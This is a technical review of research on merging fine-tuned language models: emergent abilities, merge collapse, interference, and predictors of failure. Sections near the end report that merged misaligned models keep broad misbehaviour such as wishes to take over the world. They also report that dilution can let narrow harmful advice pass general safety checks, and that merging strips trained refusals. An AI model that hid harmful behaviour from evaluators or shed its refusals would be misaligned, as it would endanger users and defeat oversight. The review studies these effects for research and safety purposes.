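Their second, stronger objection is that GSM-Hard mostly changes the numbers in familiar problems and keeps the question format, while their own test adds conditions. The GSM-Hard prompts also contained eight worked examples of turning a problem into a program, which showed how to combine the two skills. In the marriage test, chaining likewise began to work only once the adapters were given worked examples.

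Chen and colleagues also applied the learned-weight method to their marriage test, using Llama-7B. They set the weights with half of the two-step answers and tested on the other half. The merge scored 21%, compared with 3% for plain averaging. Most answers were still wrong, and this time the method used examples of the target task.

Anyone who has such examples could train on them directly. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) compared this with merging, using 958 public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B and 100 examples of each of 62 tasks. Merges tuned on the examples often beat the base model but were little better than a new adapter trained on the same examples. When the merge included that new adapter, replacing the public adapters with random numbers made hardly any difference. They did find real transfer when they trained a set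 of adapters specially to be relevant to the target tasks.

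## Can a merged model do what none of its parents can?

Several groups report that merging gave a model abilities that none of its parents had. This can mean that the merged model scores higher than every parent, which overlap between tasks is enough to explain, as in the earlier linear example. It can also mean that the model answers particular questions that all its parents got wrong, or that it is good at something all its parents are bad at. Most people would understand a new ability in this last sense, which is much harder to show.

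### Merging finance and mathematics models

Ueda, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*, used three public models made from Llama 3 8B by continued pretraining, which is further training on a large collection of text from one field. The fields were finance, mathematics and Japanese. The researchers first merged each model with the original Llama, then merged the two best results, and finally added the remaining one. For every merge, they tried nine settings and kept the one that scored best on their benchmark of 18 financial tasks, which range from classifying headlines to calculating with figures from company reports. The table gives average scores for task arithmetic.

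| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.9 |
| Finance model | 35.9 |
| Mathematics model | 23.9 |
| Japanese model | 25.3 |
| Finance model merged with Llama | 36.5 |
| Mathematics model merged with Llama | 27.4 |
| Merge of the two models above | 38.9 |
| The same merge with Japanese added | 37.8 |

The merged finance and mathematics model scored 2.4 points above the better of its two parents. Ueda and colleagues found that even choosing the better parent separately for each task would have scored 2.0 points lower on average than the merged model. The gains were especially large on questions that require calculations with financial documents, and the researchers describe them as emergent reasoning skills.

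However, merging the mathematics model with plain Llama had already produced an advantage of 1.8 points on the same strict measure. That merge adds no second skill and only weakens the changes that mathematics training made, so a lead of this size can arise without combining skills. Combining skills is still a plausible explanation for the later merge's two-point lead, because both of its parents had already benefited from being merged with Llama. But a lead that small is weak evidence that the merged model has an ability neither parent had.

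Running the tests with three random seeds changed the scores very little, but the repeats used the same questions, and some of the calculation tasks have only 100 or 200 of them. The researchers also used the benchmark scores to choose the settings.

The paper also examines individual answers. One question was how much a line in a company's accounts would have changed between 2017 and 2018 if the 2018 figure had been $20 million. The 2017 figure was −$46 million, so the answer is $66 million. Both ingredients answered incorrectly and the merge answered correctly, although its working first treated the −46 as a change from the year before. On another question, about a percentage change in revenue, the mathematics ingredient correctly answered 79.5%, but the merge needlessly rescaled one of the figures and answered 0.81%. Two examples aren't enough to tell which kind of change is more common.

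Adding the Japanese model lowered the average score by about one point with task arithmetic and by almost seven with TIES. Similarity between the parents' weights didn't help predict new skills. Merges of more similar models gained more over their parents' average, but similarity had no clear relation to whether a merge would beat its best parent.

In 2025, Markus Buehler's group at MIT reported gains from merging materials-science models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but not from merging models with 1.7 billion. The group tested too few models to establish that size was the reason.

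### Questions that every parent failed

In *Model Merging to Evolution*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for new abilities question by question. Their method, MERGEvolve, starts with ten parents, each a LoRA fine-tune of Google's small Gemma 2 2B model trained on a different part of a collection of instruction data. It merges them, giving more weight to the parents that do best on the target task. It then makes ten copies of the merged model with small random changes to the weights, tests them on the target task, and moves the model toward the changes that helped. It repeats this ten times.

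The researchers set aside 200 questions from each benchmark for this tuning. The final model therefore comes from merging, followed by some trial-and-error training on labelled examples of the target task.

To test whether the final model could do what none of its parents could, they took the test questions that all ten parents had failed and counted how many it answered correctly. The last column of the table shows roughly what random guessing would score.

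| Benchmark | Form of answer | Failed questions now solved (%) | Random guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Usually four choices | 13.95 | 25 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Four choices | 9.46 | 25 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | Up to ten choices | 7.81 | 10 or more |
| DROP (reading and counting) | Written | 6.32 | About 0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | Written | 2.26 | About 0 |

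Wang and colleagues conclude that MERGEvolve produces capabilities that the parents lack. But on the questions that no parent solved, the final model did worse than random guessing in all three multiple-choice benchmarks.

A merged model could score below chance here and still have learned something. Its parents may often have chosen the same plausible wrong answer, and the merged model will tend to choose it too. Guessing is therefore too strict a baseline for a merged model, but it does show that a model with no skill can get a tenth of these questions right.

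The parents' existing answers could provide a fairer baseline. One could leave out each parent in turn, collect the questions that the other nine failed, and count how many the omitted parent solves. If an ordinary parent also solves about 14% of these questions on ARC-Challenge, the final model's result is not evidence of a new ability.

Guessing can't explain the results on DROP and MATH, where the model has to write its answer, but ordinary variation between runs might. Suppose a model solves each of a set of hard questions in 5% of attempts. Ten attempts will all fail on about 60% of the questions, and an eleventh will solve 5% of those, even though the model hasn't changed. That 5% is about the rate on DROP and more than twice the rate on MATH. Ten parents with slightly different weights resemble ten such attempts. Wang and colleagues give no margin of error for these rates.

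The comparison also leaves out the base model, Gemma. Fine-tuning can damage skills the base model had, and merging can restore them, as Ueda and colleagues found when they merged their models with Llama. Before any fine-tuning, Gemma may have been able to answer questions that all ten parents failed. The ARC-Challenge scores fit this explanation. The best parent scored 57.3%, while five merging methods, including simple weighted averaging, scored between 69.0% and 70.1%. MERGEvolve's merging formula also multiplies the parents' changes by a coefficient that the researchers list as 0.00001. If they used that value, the merged model started out almost identical to Gemma.

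The parents may have failed some questions because their answers were badly formatted. One model trained on the data from all ten parents scored 13.6% on MMLU, and a TIES merge scored 19.5%. Wrong choices alone are unlikely to produce scores so far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the scoring probably rejected many answers that were not in the expected form. If the same thing happened to the parents, the final model could get some of the questions they failed just by formatting its answers better.

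Wang and colleagues also tuned models on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and tested them on a different benchmark, MATH. The MERGEvolve model scored 13.3%, higher than the other merging methods they compared (10.3% to 12.6%) but lower than the best single parent (14.3%).

An earlier method produced much higher rates, but with a looser count. In *Model Swarms*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from ten versions of Gemma 7B and moved a group of models through the space of possible weights, pulling each toward the best positions found so far. They counted a question as solved if at least one of the final models got it right. By this count, the final group solved 36.0% to 53.5% of the questions that all the starting models had failed.

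If a question counts as solved when at least one model answers it correctly, ten models guessing independently would solve 94% of four-choice questions. The models in a swarm are related, so they disagree less than independent guessers. Still, a group can score well on this measure just by giving many different answers.

### Why a newly solved question need not be a new ability

A merged model can also correctly answer a question that both its parents get wrong, without luck or new knowledge. Suppose the possible answers are A, B and C, and B is correct. One parent gives them scores of 3, 2.5 and 0, so it chooses A. The other gives them 0, 2.5 and 3, so it chooses C. Their average scores are 1.5, 2.5 and 1.5, so a merged model whose outputs are close to that average chooses B.

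Both parents ranked the correct answer a close second, and their mistakes happened to cancel. This is useful, but the merged model has only brought out knowledge that was already in its parents.

An averaged model can also fail questions that one of its parents got right, so counting only the gains is misleading. On MMLU, the final MERGEvolve model solved 9.46% of the questions that every parent had failed, yet its total score was only 0.6 points above the best parent's.

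A model has an ability if it succeeds fairly reliably on new questions of a recognizable kind. A good test of whether merging can create an ability would use a task on which all the parents do badly and a jointly trained model does well, so that if the merged model fails, we know the task wasn't impossible. Zhou and Rodolà published such a test in September 2026.

### Reading a secret word from another model's activity

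The models they merged are activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about the internal activity of another model. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, developed the versions used here. They run the other model on some text and record its activity at one layer as a list of vectors. They then give the oracle a prompt that contains a placeholder for each vector, followed by a question in plain English. Near the start of the oracle's own processing, they add each vector v to the oracle's activity h at the matching placeholder:

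h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The factor ‖h‖/‖v‖ scales the vector v to the same length as the activation h it is added to. The oracle then writes its answer like any other language model.

One parent learned to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. The other learned to answer questions about a model's instructions, such as what tone it was supposed to use. A third oracle was trained on both kinds of data. All three are LoRA adapters.

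The test came from *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, in which Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game, each with its own secret word, such as "smile". Each model gives hints about its word but never states it or confirms a correct guess. The word doesn't appear in the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

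Asking these models directly for the secret word never worked, and clever prompts worked 2.4% of the time. A different language model that read their hints guessed the word in 54.5% of cases, so the word does shape what the models write. An oracle has to find the word in the models' internal activity instead. None of the oracles was trained on this task or on activity from any fine-tuned model.

### Joint training produced an ability that no merge matched

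Zhou and Rodolà counted how often each oracle named the secret word, excluding prompts on which the base model could already reveal it. They merged the two parents in several ways, including different weightings, task arithmetic and TIES. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B.

| Oracle | Secret words recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| Parents | At most 9.5 |
| Merges | 6.2 to 12.6 |
| Jointly trained | 23.7 |

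This ability is superadditive. The two parents' scores add up to at most 19%, and the jointly trained oracle scored higher than that. The best merge beat the best parent by about three points, but joint training beat that parent by 14, so merging produced only a small part of the ability.

The same merge did much better on the kind of task an oracle had trained on. It achieved 84% of the joint oracle's accuracy gain over the base model in classification and 53% in finding secret words.

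Some of the joint oracle's lead could come from the quantity of its training data alone, since it combined both kinds of data and so probably trained on more examples than either parent. Karvonen and colleagues tested how much quantity matters by adding a third task, in which the oracle predicts the words before or after the recorded activity. Adding this task improved most scores even with the total held at 400,000 examples, and increasing the total to a million improved them further, so variety and quantity both help. Training a joint oracle on half of each parent's data would separate the two effects, but Zhou and Rodolà report no such control.

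Joint training could also look more superadditive than it is if a parent was trained with a less suitable learning rate. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles trained only on questions about instructions were sensitive to the learning rate. On another secret-keeping test, in which the oracle has to work out the user's gender, these oracles scored 91% with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best.

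### How much of the joint update the parents can supply

Zhou and Rodolà argue that merging fails here because the parents' updates don't contain what the joint oracle learned. Write Δ₁ and Δ₂ for the weight changes in the two parents and Δ_J for those in the joint oracle. They searched for the two numbers α and β that minimize

‖Δ_J − αΔ₁ − βΔ₂‖²

The best combination captured 37% of the squared length of the joint update in Qwen3-8B and 30% in Gemma 2 9B. Giving every weight matrix its own α and β raised these only to 40% and 33%. The part that no parent covered therefore made up between 60% and 70% of the squared length, compared with 28% in the linear example with three weights.

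This fits Crisostomi's account, in which merging approximates joint training less well as training continues. For these oracles, it had evidently become a poor approximation.

The researchers then put the missing part back. They started with the best combination of the parents and gradually added the remainder, R:

αΔ₁ + βΔ₂ + γR, with γ going from 0 to 1

Accuracy on Qwen3-8B rose from 9.7% to 23.7%, staying within 1.4 points of a straight line. The remainder recovered no secret words when applied alone to the base model, so it seems to work only together with what the parents supply.

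The recovery is expected, since the formula gives back the joint oracle at γ = 1. The ability returned gradually, though, which is more informative because it means a merge that reached part of the remainder should recover part of the ability.

The merges captured only a small share of the joint update, but that may not be why they failed to find secret words. The same merges kept most of the classification skill, so a model can lose most of an update and still keep most of an ability that came with it. Two joint oracles trained with different random seeds might also have quite different updates. Comparing two such oracles would be worthwhile. If the second captured only 40% of the first one's update and was still good at finding secret words, the low share would not explain why merging failed.

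Zhou and Rodolà also note that the parents' updates were almost at right angles, with cosines of 0.08 and 0.04, and conclude that interference was not the problem. Updates at right angles can still interfere, as the earlier two-weight example showed, but their main result doesn't depend on that conclusion. No weighting of the parents came close to the joint oracle, and neither did TIES, which chooses weights entry by entry and so isn't limited to sums of the form αΔ₁ + βΔ₂. MERGEvolve's random changes aren't limited to such sums either, but the method needs labelled questions to find out which changes help.

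### Untrained behaviour that both parents share

The opposite case is an ability that both parents have although neither was trained for it. Zhou and Rodolà studied this using emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful answer makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics. A model trained to give bad medical advice might produce answers that recommend self-harm or express a wish to take over the world. Researchers can quickly realign such models, but *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes the effect as an easy way for bad actors to misalign a model broadly.

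The experiment used two kinds of parent model, one trained on bad medical advice and the other on risky financial advice, with versions of each based on Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Eight general questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world, measured broad misbehaviour, and similar questions set in a hospital or a bank measured the narrow behaviour. Another language model judged the answers, and the score was the share of coherent answers it rated as misaligned.

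The merges mixed the updates of a parent and a partner:

(1 − λ)Δ_parent + λΔ_partner

When both models were misaligned, the researchers compared the merged model's score with the average of the parents' scores, weighted by each parent's share of the merge. For example, if the parents misbehave in 40% and 20% of answers, an equal merge would be expected to misbehave in 30%, so one that misbehaves in 27% has kept 90% of the behaviour. For comparison, they also merged a misaligned parent with a benign adapter trained on something unrelated. The table gives the percentage of broad misbehaviour that remained.

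| Partner's weight λ | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, benign partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, benign partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89 | 78 | 92 | 77 |
| 0.2 | 91 | 62 | 86 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 83 | 37 | 88 | 19 |
| 0.4 | 96 | 10 | 83 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 1 | 92 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 0 | 91 | 0 |

Merges kept 83% to 96% of the misbehaviour at every weight tested when both parents shared it, but only 1% at an equal mix when the partner was benign. The benign columns appear to show the share of the original parent's score, which would be 50% at an equal mix if it fell in proportion to that parent's weight. The contrast is therefore a little smaller than the table suggests, although 1% is still far below 50%.

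The two misaligned parents learned from different data, so neither parent's training explains why the merged model kept the behaviour so well. One possible explanation is the idea, from the section on held-out tasks, that averaging preserves whatever the parents' task vectors share. Earlier work cited by Zhou and Rodolà supports the idea of a shared part. It found that emergent misalignment concentrates in one direction of a model's internal activity, and that different models converge on that direction.

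The result means that someone who merges two harmful models trained on different topics can't count on the mixture to weaken their general misbehaviour.

### Broad misbehaviour fades before the narrow harm

Merging with a benign partner reduced both kinds of misbehaviour, but at different rates. In the Qwen model trained on bad medical advice, 10% of the broad misbehaviour remained at λ = 0.4, compared with 37% of the tendency to give harmful answers to medical questions.

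The researchers tested four misaligned models at seven weights each. In 22 of these 28 cases, significantly more of the narrow behaviour remained than of the broad one, and in no case did significantly more of the broad behaviour remain. They repeated the Llama tests with two other partners, one trained on mathematics and the other on retrieval, and got nearly the same result. Changing the judge's cut-off for a misaligned answer didn't reverse the pattern.

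They also replaced the benign partner with random numbers of the same overall size. The table gives the percentage of each behaviour that remained at λ = 0.25.

| Misaligned parent | Broad misbehaviour left | Narrow harm left |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 38 | 67 |
| Qwen, financial | 87 | 88 |
| Llama, medical | 36 | 56 |
| Llama, financial | 60 | 68 |

The size of the gap clearly varies, and for the Qwen financial model there was hardly any at this weight.

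This matters for safety checks. Suppose someone merges a suspicious adapter with harmless ones and asks the result general questions to see whether it is misaligned. It may pass the check and still give dangerous advice on the topic of the original training. A check on that topic would reveal the harm, but only if the tester knows which topic to ask about. (Merging can also remove refusals that a parent was trained to give, which is the loss of a trained skill.)

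Diluting the training data with harmless material seems to have much the same effect as diluting the weights. Karvonen and colleagues trained six models on data that was half ordinary conversations and half bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous extreme sports. The narrow behaviours remained, but only one model showed emergent misalignment.

A strong enough partner can remove both the broad and the narrow misbehaviour. In most experiments, Zhou and Rodolà rescaled the partner's update to match the size of the misaligned one. Without that rescaling, a mixture with just 10% of the retrieval adapter eliminated both behaviours, but with the mathematics adapter, the gap between them remained.

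### Why the broad behaviour might be more fragile

Zhou and Rodolà suggest that the weights store the narrow behaviour more redundantly than the broad misbehaviour. To test this, they deleted entries from a misaligned parent's update without merging it. In Qwen, keeping the largest quarter of entries preserved 74% of the broad misbehaviour and 86% of the narrow harm, while keeping a random quarter preserved neither. Across 30 random deletions of different sizes, the narrow behaviour always survived better.

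A simpler explanation may be that the deletion weakened the whole update. Deleting half of the entries at random roughly halves the update's total effect on the model, unless one scales up the remaining entries. DARE does scale them up, and in the researchers' comparison of merging methods it preserved both behaviours about as well as plain linear merging. This suggests that the losses in the deletion test came mostly from weakening the update, rather than from removing particular entries. If the broad behaviour needs a stronger update to appear, it will disappear first whenever the update gets weaker, whether or not the narrow behaviour is stored redundantly.

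TIES weakened the parents' behaviours more than any other method. At λ = 0.1 in Qwen, it kept 48% of the broad misbehaviour and 66% of the narrow harm, while linear merging kept 85% of each. Its steps for reducing interference evidently don't preserve all of a parent's behaviours.

### How far these results extend

Zhou and Rodolà merged only LoRA adapters, not fully fine-tuned models, in which training can also change the word embeddings and other weights that the adapters don't change. They also used just two test beds, one for an ability that both parents lack and one for a behaviour that one or both parents have. The evidence that merging can't recreate a superadditive ability therefore comes from a single ability, and the accuracy figures for merges cover only one base model.

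The misalignment results depend on a language model's judgement. A second model from another developer mostly agreed with it, as did a human who rated 62 answers. The small number of questions is a larger problem. The main experiments scored about 1,400 coherent answers per setting, but those answers covered only eight questions on each side of the comparison, and the researchers wrote the financial ones themselves. Collecting more answers to the same questions makes the scores more precise but doesn't show whether other questions would give the same gap.

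Individual percentages also need some caution. Two tables in the paper report what seems to be the same linear merge of the Qwen medical model with a benign partner at λ = 0.25, but one shows 51% of the broad misbehaviour remaining and the other shows 36%.

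## When does merging destroy what the parents could do?

Most merges lose a little of what the parents learned, and some lose nearly all of it. The usual explanation is interference, but the term covers two different problems, and methods like TIES fix only one of them.

### Harmless noise and real conflict

Suppose training raised a weight by 0.8 in one parent, whose task requires the change, and lowered the same weight by 0.1 in three others, which made no difference to their tasks. The average change is (0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1)/4, or 0.125, less than a sixth of what the first task requires. In this case, TIES discards the three small changes and, at λ = 1, adds the full 0.8.

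Many of the changes fine-tuning makes to a network seem to be noise of this kind. In the paper that introduced TIES, Yadav and colleagues reset the smallest 80% of entries in the task vectors of eleven models to zero, and performance hardly changed, but reversing the signs of the largest entries ruined it.

Now suppose two parents both depend on the weight, but one needs it to change by +0.8 and the other by −0.6, so no single change suits both. Plain averaging adds 0.1, which leaves the weight 0.7 away from the value each parent needs. TIES keeps only the larger change and adds 0.8, which gives the first parent exactly the value it needs but leaves the weight 1.4 away from the value the second needs.

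Joint training can avoid choosing between conflicting signs by adjusting other weights at the same time. To test how much the signs matter, Yadav and colleagues took them from a jointly trained model instead of picking them by size. The average score on eleven tasks rose from 66.4% to 72.0%, slightly above the separate parents' 71.4% and just below the jointly trained model's 73.1%. Most of the loss in this experiment therefore came from wrong signs, but finding the right ones required a jointly trained model, which makes merging unnecessary.

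Conflicts become more common as parents are added. With two T5-large parents, TIES and task arithmetic kept nearly all of the parents' accuracy, while plain averaging lost about 10%. All three got worse with each additional parent.

### Does the method matter, or the tasks?

Cao and colleagues tested whether a better method could prevent merging collapse. They took eight base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and T5 families, the largest with 14 billion parameters, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each on each of eight language tasks from the GLUE benchmark. For each base model, they merged the eight resulting parents by plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and SLERP. Plain averaging lost an average of 14% to 29% of the parents' accuracy, depending on the base model.

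They also drew 25 random groups of eight from 64 public LoRA adapters for Mistral 7B. In two-thirds of the groups, the worst-affected task lost more than 30% of its score, and only one group stayed within 10% of the original models.

These figures describe the worst of eight tasks, so they make collapse look more common than it is for a single task. If every task independently had a 13% chance of losing that much, 67% of the groups would contain at least one such loss. In one group, plain averaging cut one task's score by 78%, while the other seven results ranged from a loss of 17% to a gain of 17%. The groups have 200 places filled from 64 adapters, so each adapter appears in about three groups, and a few fragile adapters could account for many of the bad results.

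The researchers then compared the effects of task and method with an analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain. Task had a very strong effect in both collections, but the differences between methods were not significant (p = 0.575 for GLUE and 0.987 for the adapters).

The first half of this finding is well supported. The second half is hard to reconcile with the results for DARE, which lost about 42% on average across the eight GLUE base models, twice as much as plain averaging. The test that gave a p-value of 0.575 is unlikely to have included all those merges. It also compared methods without controlling for task, so the huge differences between tasks counted as noise and could have hidden a modest effect of method. A safer conclusion is that plain averaging, task arithmetic and SLERP all fail on the same tasks, which is unsurprising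 because the three operations are so similar.

### The strange scores on WNLI

The sharpest drop in the study is on WNLI, a GLUE task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. With Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 12.7% after plain averaging. Random guessing would score about 50%, because there are only two possible answers.

*A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) counts only 634 training and 70 validation examples in the dataset. The percentages fit 71 examples slightly better, with 60 correct before the merge and 9 after. Even with so few examples, 9 correct answers is far too few to be bad luck. Reversing all of the merged model's answers would give a score of 87.3%, which is higher than its parent's.

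| Qwen2.5 size | WNLI parent (%) | Plain average (%) | Plain average with every answer reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 73.2 | 38.0 | 62.0 |
| 7B | 78.9 | 19.7 | 80.3 |
| 14B | 84.5 | 12.7 | 87.3 |

The larger the model, the more reliably the merge is wrong. Something in it can evidently still tell the two kinds of example apart.

One possible reason is how the dataset was built. *GLUE* (2018) warns that some validation examples reuse a sentence from the training set but have the opposite answer, so a model that memorized its training data gets them wrong. A merged model that kept the memorized answers but lost the reasoning would score below chance. *Human vs. Muppet* (2019) reports that no system on the GLUE leaderboard at the time had done better on this dataset than always giving the most common answer.

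A mix-up over labels seems more likely. In the widely used Hugging Face copy of GLUE, 1 means "follows" in WNLI, but 0 means "follows" in two closely related tasks, RTE and QNLI. If the parents learned to answer with these numbers, a merged model that treats WNLI questions like RTE questions would give the wrong label even when it correctly judged whether one sentence follows from the other. The same merged models scored 85% to 89% on RTE. Retraining the parents to answer in words would settle the question. Until someone does, the 12.7% score is evidence that the answers changed, and the 72-point drop shouldn't be counted as lost skill.

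QQP, the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, looks like a more ordinary collapse. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 63.2% under all five methods. That is exactly the share of validation pairs that are not duplicates, so these merges probably answered "no" to everything. Cao and colleagues measure loss relative to the parent's score, so the loss is 28% for QQP, compared with 75% for WNLI under plain averaging. By this measure, WNLI's reversed answers are a far worse collapse than QQP's uninformative ones.

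DARE failed differently at the same size. Its merged model scored 0.0% on two tasks that have only two possible answers. Guessing or always giving the same answer would have scored above zero, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers.

### Clashing representations

If the tasks determine which merges fail, some property of the tasks should predict failure. Cao and colleagues compared two kinds of measurement on all 28 pairs of Qwen2.5-3B parents. The first kind measures conflict between the parents' weights, for example by the share of entries with opposite signs or the cosine between the task vectors. The second measures the distance between the parents' last-layer features on the same inputs, five from each task.

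The distance between features correlated significantly with the loss for every method except DARE (p-values of 0.001 to 0.006). None of the four weight measurements correlated significantly with the loss for any method. With 28 pairs, those significant p-values correspond to correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6, while the best weight measurement would have a correlation of about 0.33. Feature distance is the better predictor here, but by less than a reader might infer from the p-values.

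The pattern also held when the researchers merged all eight parents. WNLI and QQP had the most unusual features and suffered the largest losses. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation between a task's difficulty score, which is based on these distances, and its smallest loss under any method is 0.89. The correlation is no weaker without WNLI, but it then depends mostly on QQP.

However, the last layer comes just before a model's answer, so parents that give different answers to the same input will look far apart there. WNLI's similarity to RTE was 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale, although the two tasks involve the same kind of question. If the labels really were reversed, the measurement picked up a clash between answer formats, which helps predict failures but is little evidence of whether the tasks themselves are incompatible.

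### A ceiling presented as a floor

The same study offers a theorem about the limits of merging. Let Δ² be the largest mean squared distance between the features of any two parents, and d the number of features. In their introduction, Cao and colleagues write that no merge by weighted averaging can have a squared error below

Δ² · d / (2(d + 1))

A merge of two parents is enough to refute this. The proof assumes that features average in the same way as weights. If so, when the parents' features are Δ apart, the midpoint is Δ/2 from each parent and has a squared error of Δ²/4. The formula instead gives Δ²/3 for two features (d = 2) and almost Δ²/2 for the thousands of features in a language model.

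The theorem itself states that *some* weighted average of the parents has an error of at most Δ²·d/(2(d + 1)), measured from any parent. This is an upper bound on the best merge's error, and the worst case is when the parents are all equally far apart. The theorem's actual lower bound is Δ²/4, because no point can be closer than Δ/2 to both of the two parents that are farthest apart.

The floor can't always be reached either, although it is the smallest attainable error according to the theorem. With three parents equally distant from each other, the best point is their centre, which has an error of Δ²/3. With eight, the error is 7Δ²/16. Once there are more features than parents, the worst case depends on the number of parents and not on the size of the model.

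A larger problem is that the theorem assumes every weighted average of the parents has a low training loss. If this means the loss on the parents' own tasks, the assumption rules out the very collapse that needs explaining. The measured link between feature distance and loss doesn't depend on the theorem, and it is a better reason to think feature distance matters.

### Is fragility a property of one parent or of a pair?

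*Will it Merge?* (Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) argues that some adapters survive almost any merge and others almost none. The researchers trained hundreds of adapters for Llama 3.2 3B, each on a passage that corrected one factual mistake. They then merged each adapter repeatedly with randomly chosen others and counted how often its correction survived.

Corrections survived merging more often when the base model had already scored the right answer almost as high as its wrong one. Adapters that had always survived also survived with new partners, whether those partners were robust or fragile. The size of the update had a correlation of only about 0.1 with survival. In a second test with 81 adapters for whole tasks, adapters also survived better when the base model was already fairly good at their task.

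Dilution could explain this even if the adapters don't conflict. Suppose the base model scores a wrong answer one point above the right one, and an adapter adds eight points to the right answer's score. Averaged with nine others, the adapter adds only 0.8 points, which is too little to correct the answer. It would be enough if the wrong answer had led by only half a point, so averaging can preserve a correction when the base model was already close to the right answer.

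In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude instead that success also depends on the partner and the method. They fine-tuned CLIP on 20 image tasks and merged all 190 pairs with five methods. They computed 28 measurements for each pair and fitted a weighted sum of them to predict how much accuracy the merge would keep. They tested this prediction on tasks left out of the fitting.

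The predictions had correlations of 0.45 to 0.70 with the actual results, so they accounted for between a fifth and a half of the variation. Two properties of a pair predicted better merging for all five methods and both sizes of CLIP: gradients (the weight changes that further training would call for) that were close together, and updates that responded to the same main directions in the input. The second goes against the intuition that parents should change separate parts of a network.

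The rest depended on the merging method. On average, two methods shared 64% of their five most important measurements, and some measurements counted in favour of one method and against another. Based on these results, parents were trained with a penalty on large gradients, but this raised the accuracy kept after merging by only 0.41 points.

The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to. The first used small adapters and averaged over random partners, which hides the effect of any particular partner. The second tested only pairs, where dilution is mild and the match between parents can matter more. Data from Cao and colleagues could help decide between them. In the group where one task lost 71% to 79%, they replaced that task with others whose features were closer to the group's, and the worst loss fell to between 18% and 19%. That is consistent with a clash between the original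 task's adapter and the group, but it would also happen if that adapter did badly in any merge. The adapter's results in other groups would show which explanation is right.

### When the whole model breaks

These studies all compare a merged model with its parents. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, instead call a merge destructive if it performs far worse than the base model the parents were trained from.

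The main example combines the official mathematics and coding versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The merge shrinks the longer of the two task vectors to the length of the shorter, averages them, and adds the average to the base model at half strength. Accuracy on school mathematics problems was 82.8% for the base model, 84.4% for the mathematics parent, 81.8% for the coding parent and 22.0% for the merge. Accuracy also fell from 74.3% to 55.7% on a general knowledge exam and from 77.0% to 66.6% on a common-sense test.

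To predict such failures, Lee and colleagues compute how much the parents' changes to each weight vary. Changes of +0.4 and −0.4 have a variance of 0.16, and changes of +0.01 and −0.01 have a variance of 0.0001, although a count of opposite signs treats them alike. Their score is

c · √(I / K)

where I is the average variance, K is the number of parents and c is the strength at which the merge applies the average. Across 22 merges from four model families, the score flagged five of the seven destructive ones and none of the 15 harmless ones. Counts of sign conflict pointed the wrong way.

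The researchers also made 14 predictions before running the tests, and 12 were right. Such predictions are rare in this field, where most explanations come after the results. But nine of the 14 merges were harmless, so predicting "harmless" every time would have got nine right. The score flagged three of the five destructive merges. Every public merge it flagged included a Qwen coding model.

In one of the misses, merging the coding model with its own instruction-tuned version cut the average over six benchmarks from 68.1% to 39.3%. Both parents had presumably moved a long way from the base model in nearly the same direction, so their changes differed little and the variance was small. Conflict between the parents can't easily explain that failure. More likely, a point partway between the base model and a very distant parent works poorly, whatever the other parent is. The total size of the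 changes also predicted collapse almost perfectly in the same data, which suggests that distance from the base matters at least as much as conflict between the parents.

Longer training increases that distance. Lee and colleagues continued pretraining one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on Japanese web pages and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, merging the two did no harm. The researchers then trained both for up to another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. Each copy got better at its own material, but their average now scored 20 points below the base model.

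The proposed repair, PRISM, averages the task vectors and then shrinks the result, setting all but the largest entries to zero. On the mathematics and coding merge, it scored 67.8% on the six benchmarks, about the same as the base model's 68.0%. But it keeps only 2.2% of the average's length, and simply scaling the whole average down to that length scored 68.1%, so most of the recovery comes from barely changing the base model. PRISM beat both the base model and the scaled-down average on four coding tests, by one to four points. On competition mathematics it scored 30.2%, well below the mathematics parent's 53.6%.

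This helps reconcile opposing claims about whether conflicts between weights predict collapse. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned their parent models on small tasks and measured conflict with ratios, signs and angles, which leave out how far fine-tuning had moved the parents' weights. That distance seems to predict whether the merged network will work at all, but it is much less useful for predicting which parent's skill a working network will lose.

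### Losing trained refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and merging can weaken this ability as it can any other skill. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues showed in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024) that popular merging methods pass on a parent's misalignment along with its expertise. They proposed generating safety examples and using them to tune the merge.

More recent results show that how much of a parent's ability survives depends heavily on the merging method. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) merged a parent trained to refuse harmful requests with parents trained for other tasks, at three model sizes up to 4 billion parameters. After plain averaging, the merged models refused at most 25% of the harmful requests in a standard test. Task arithmetic reached 50% at the largest size, with parents trained three times as long as usual. TIES, with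 or without DARE, preserved the most refusals.

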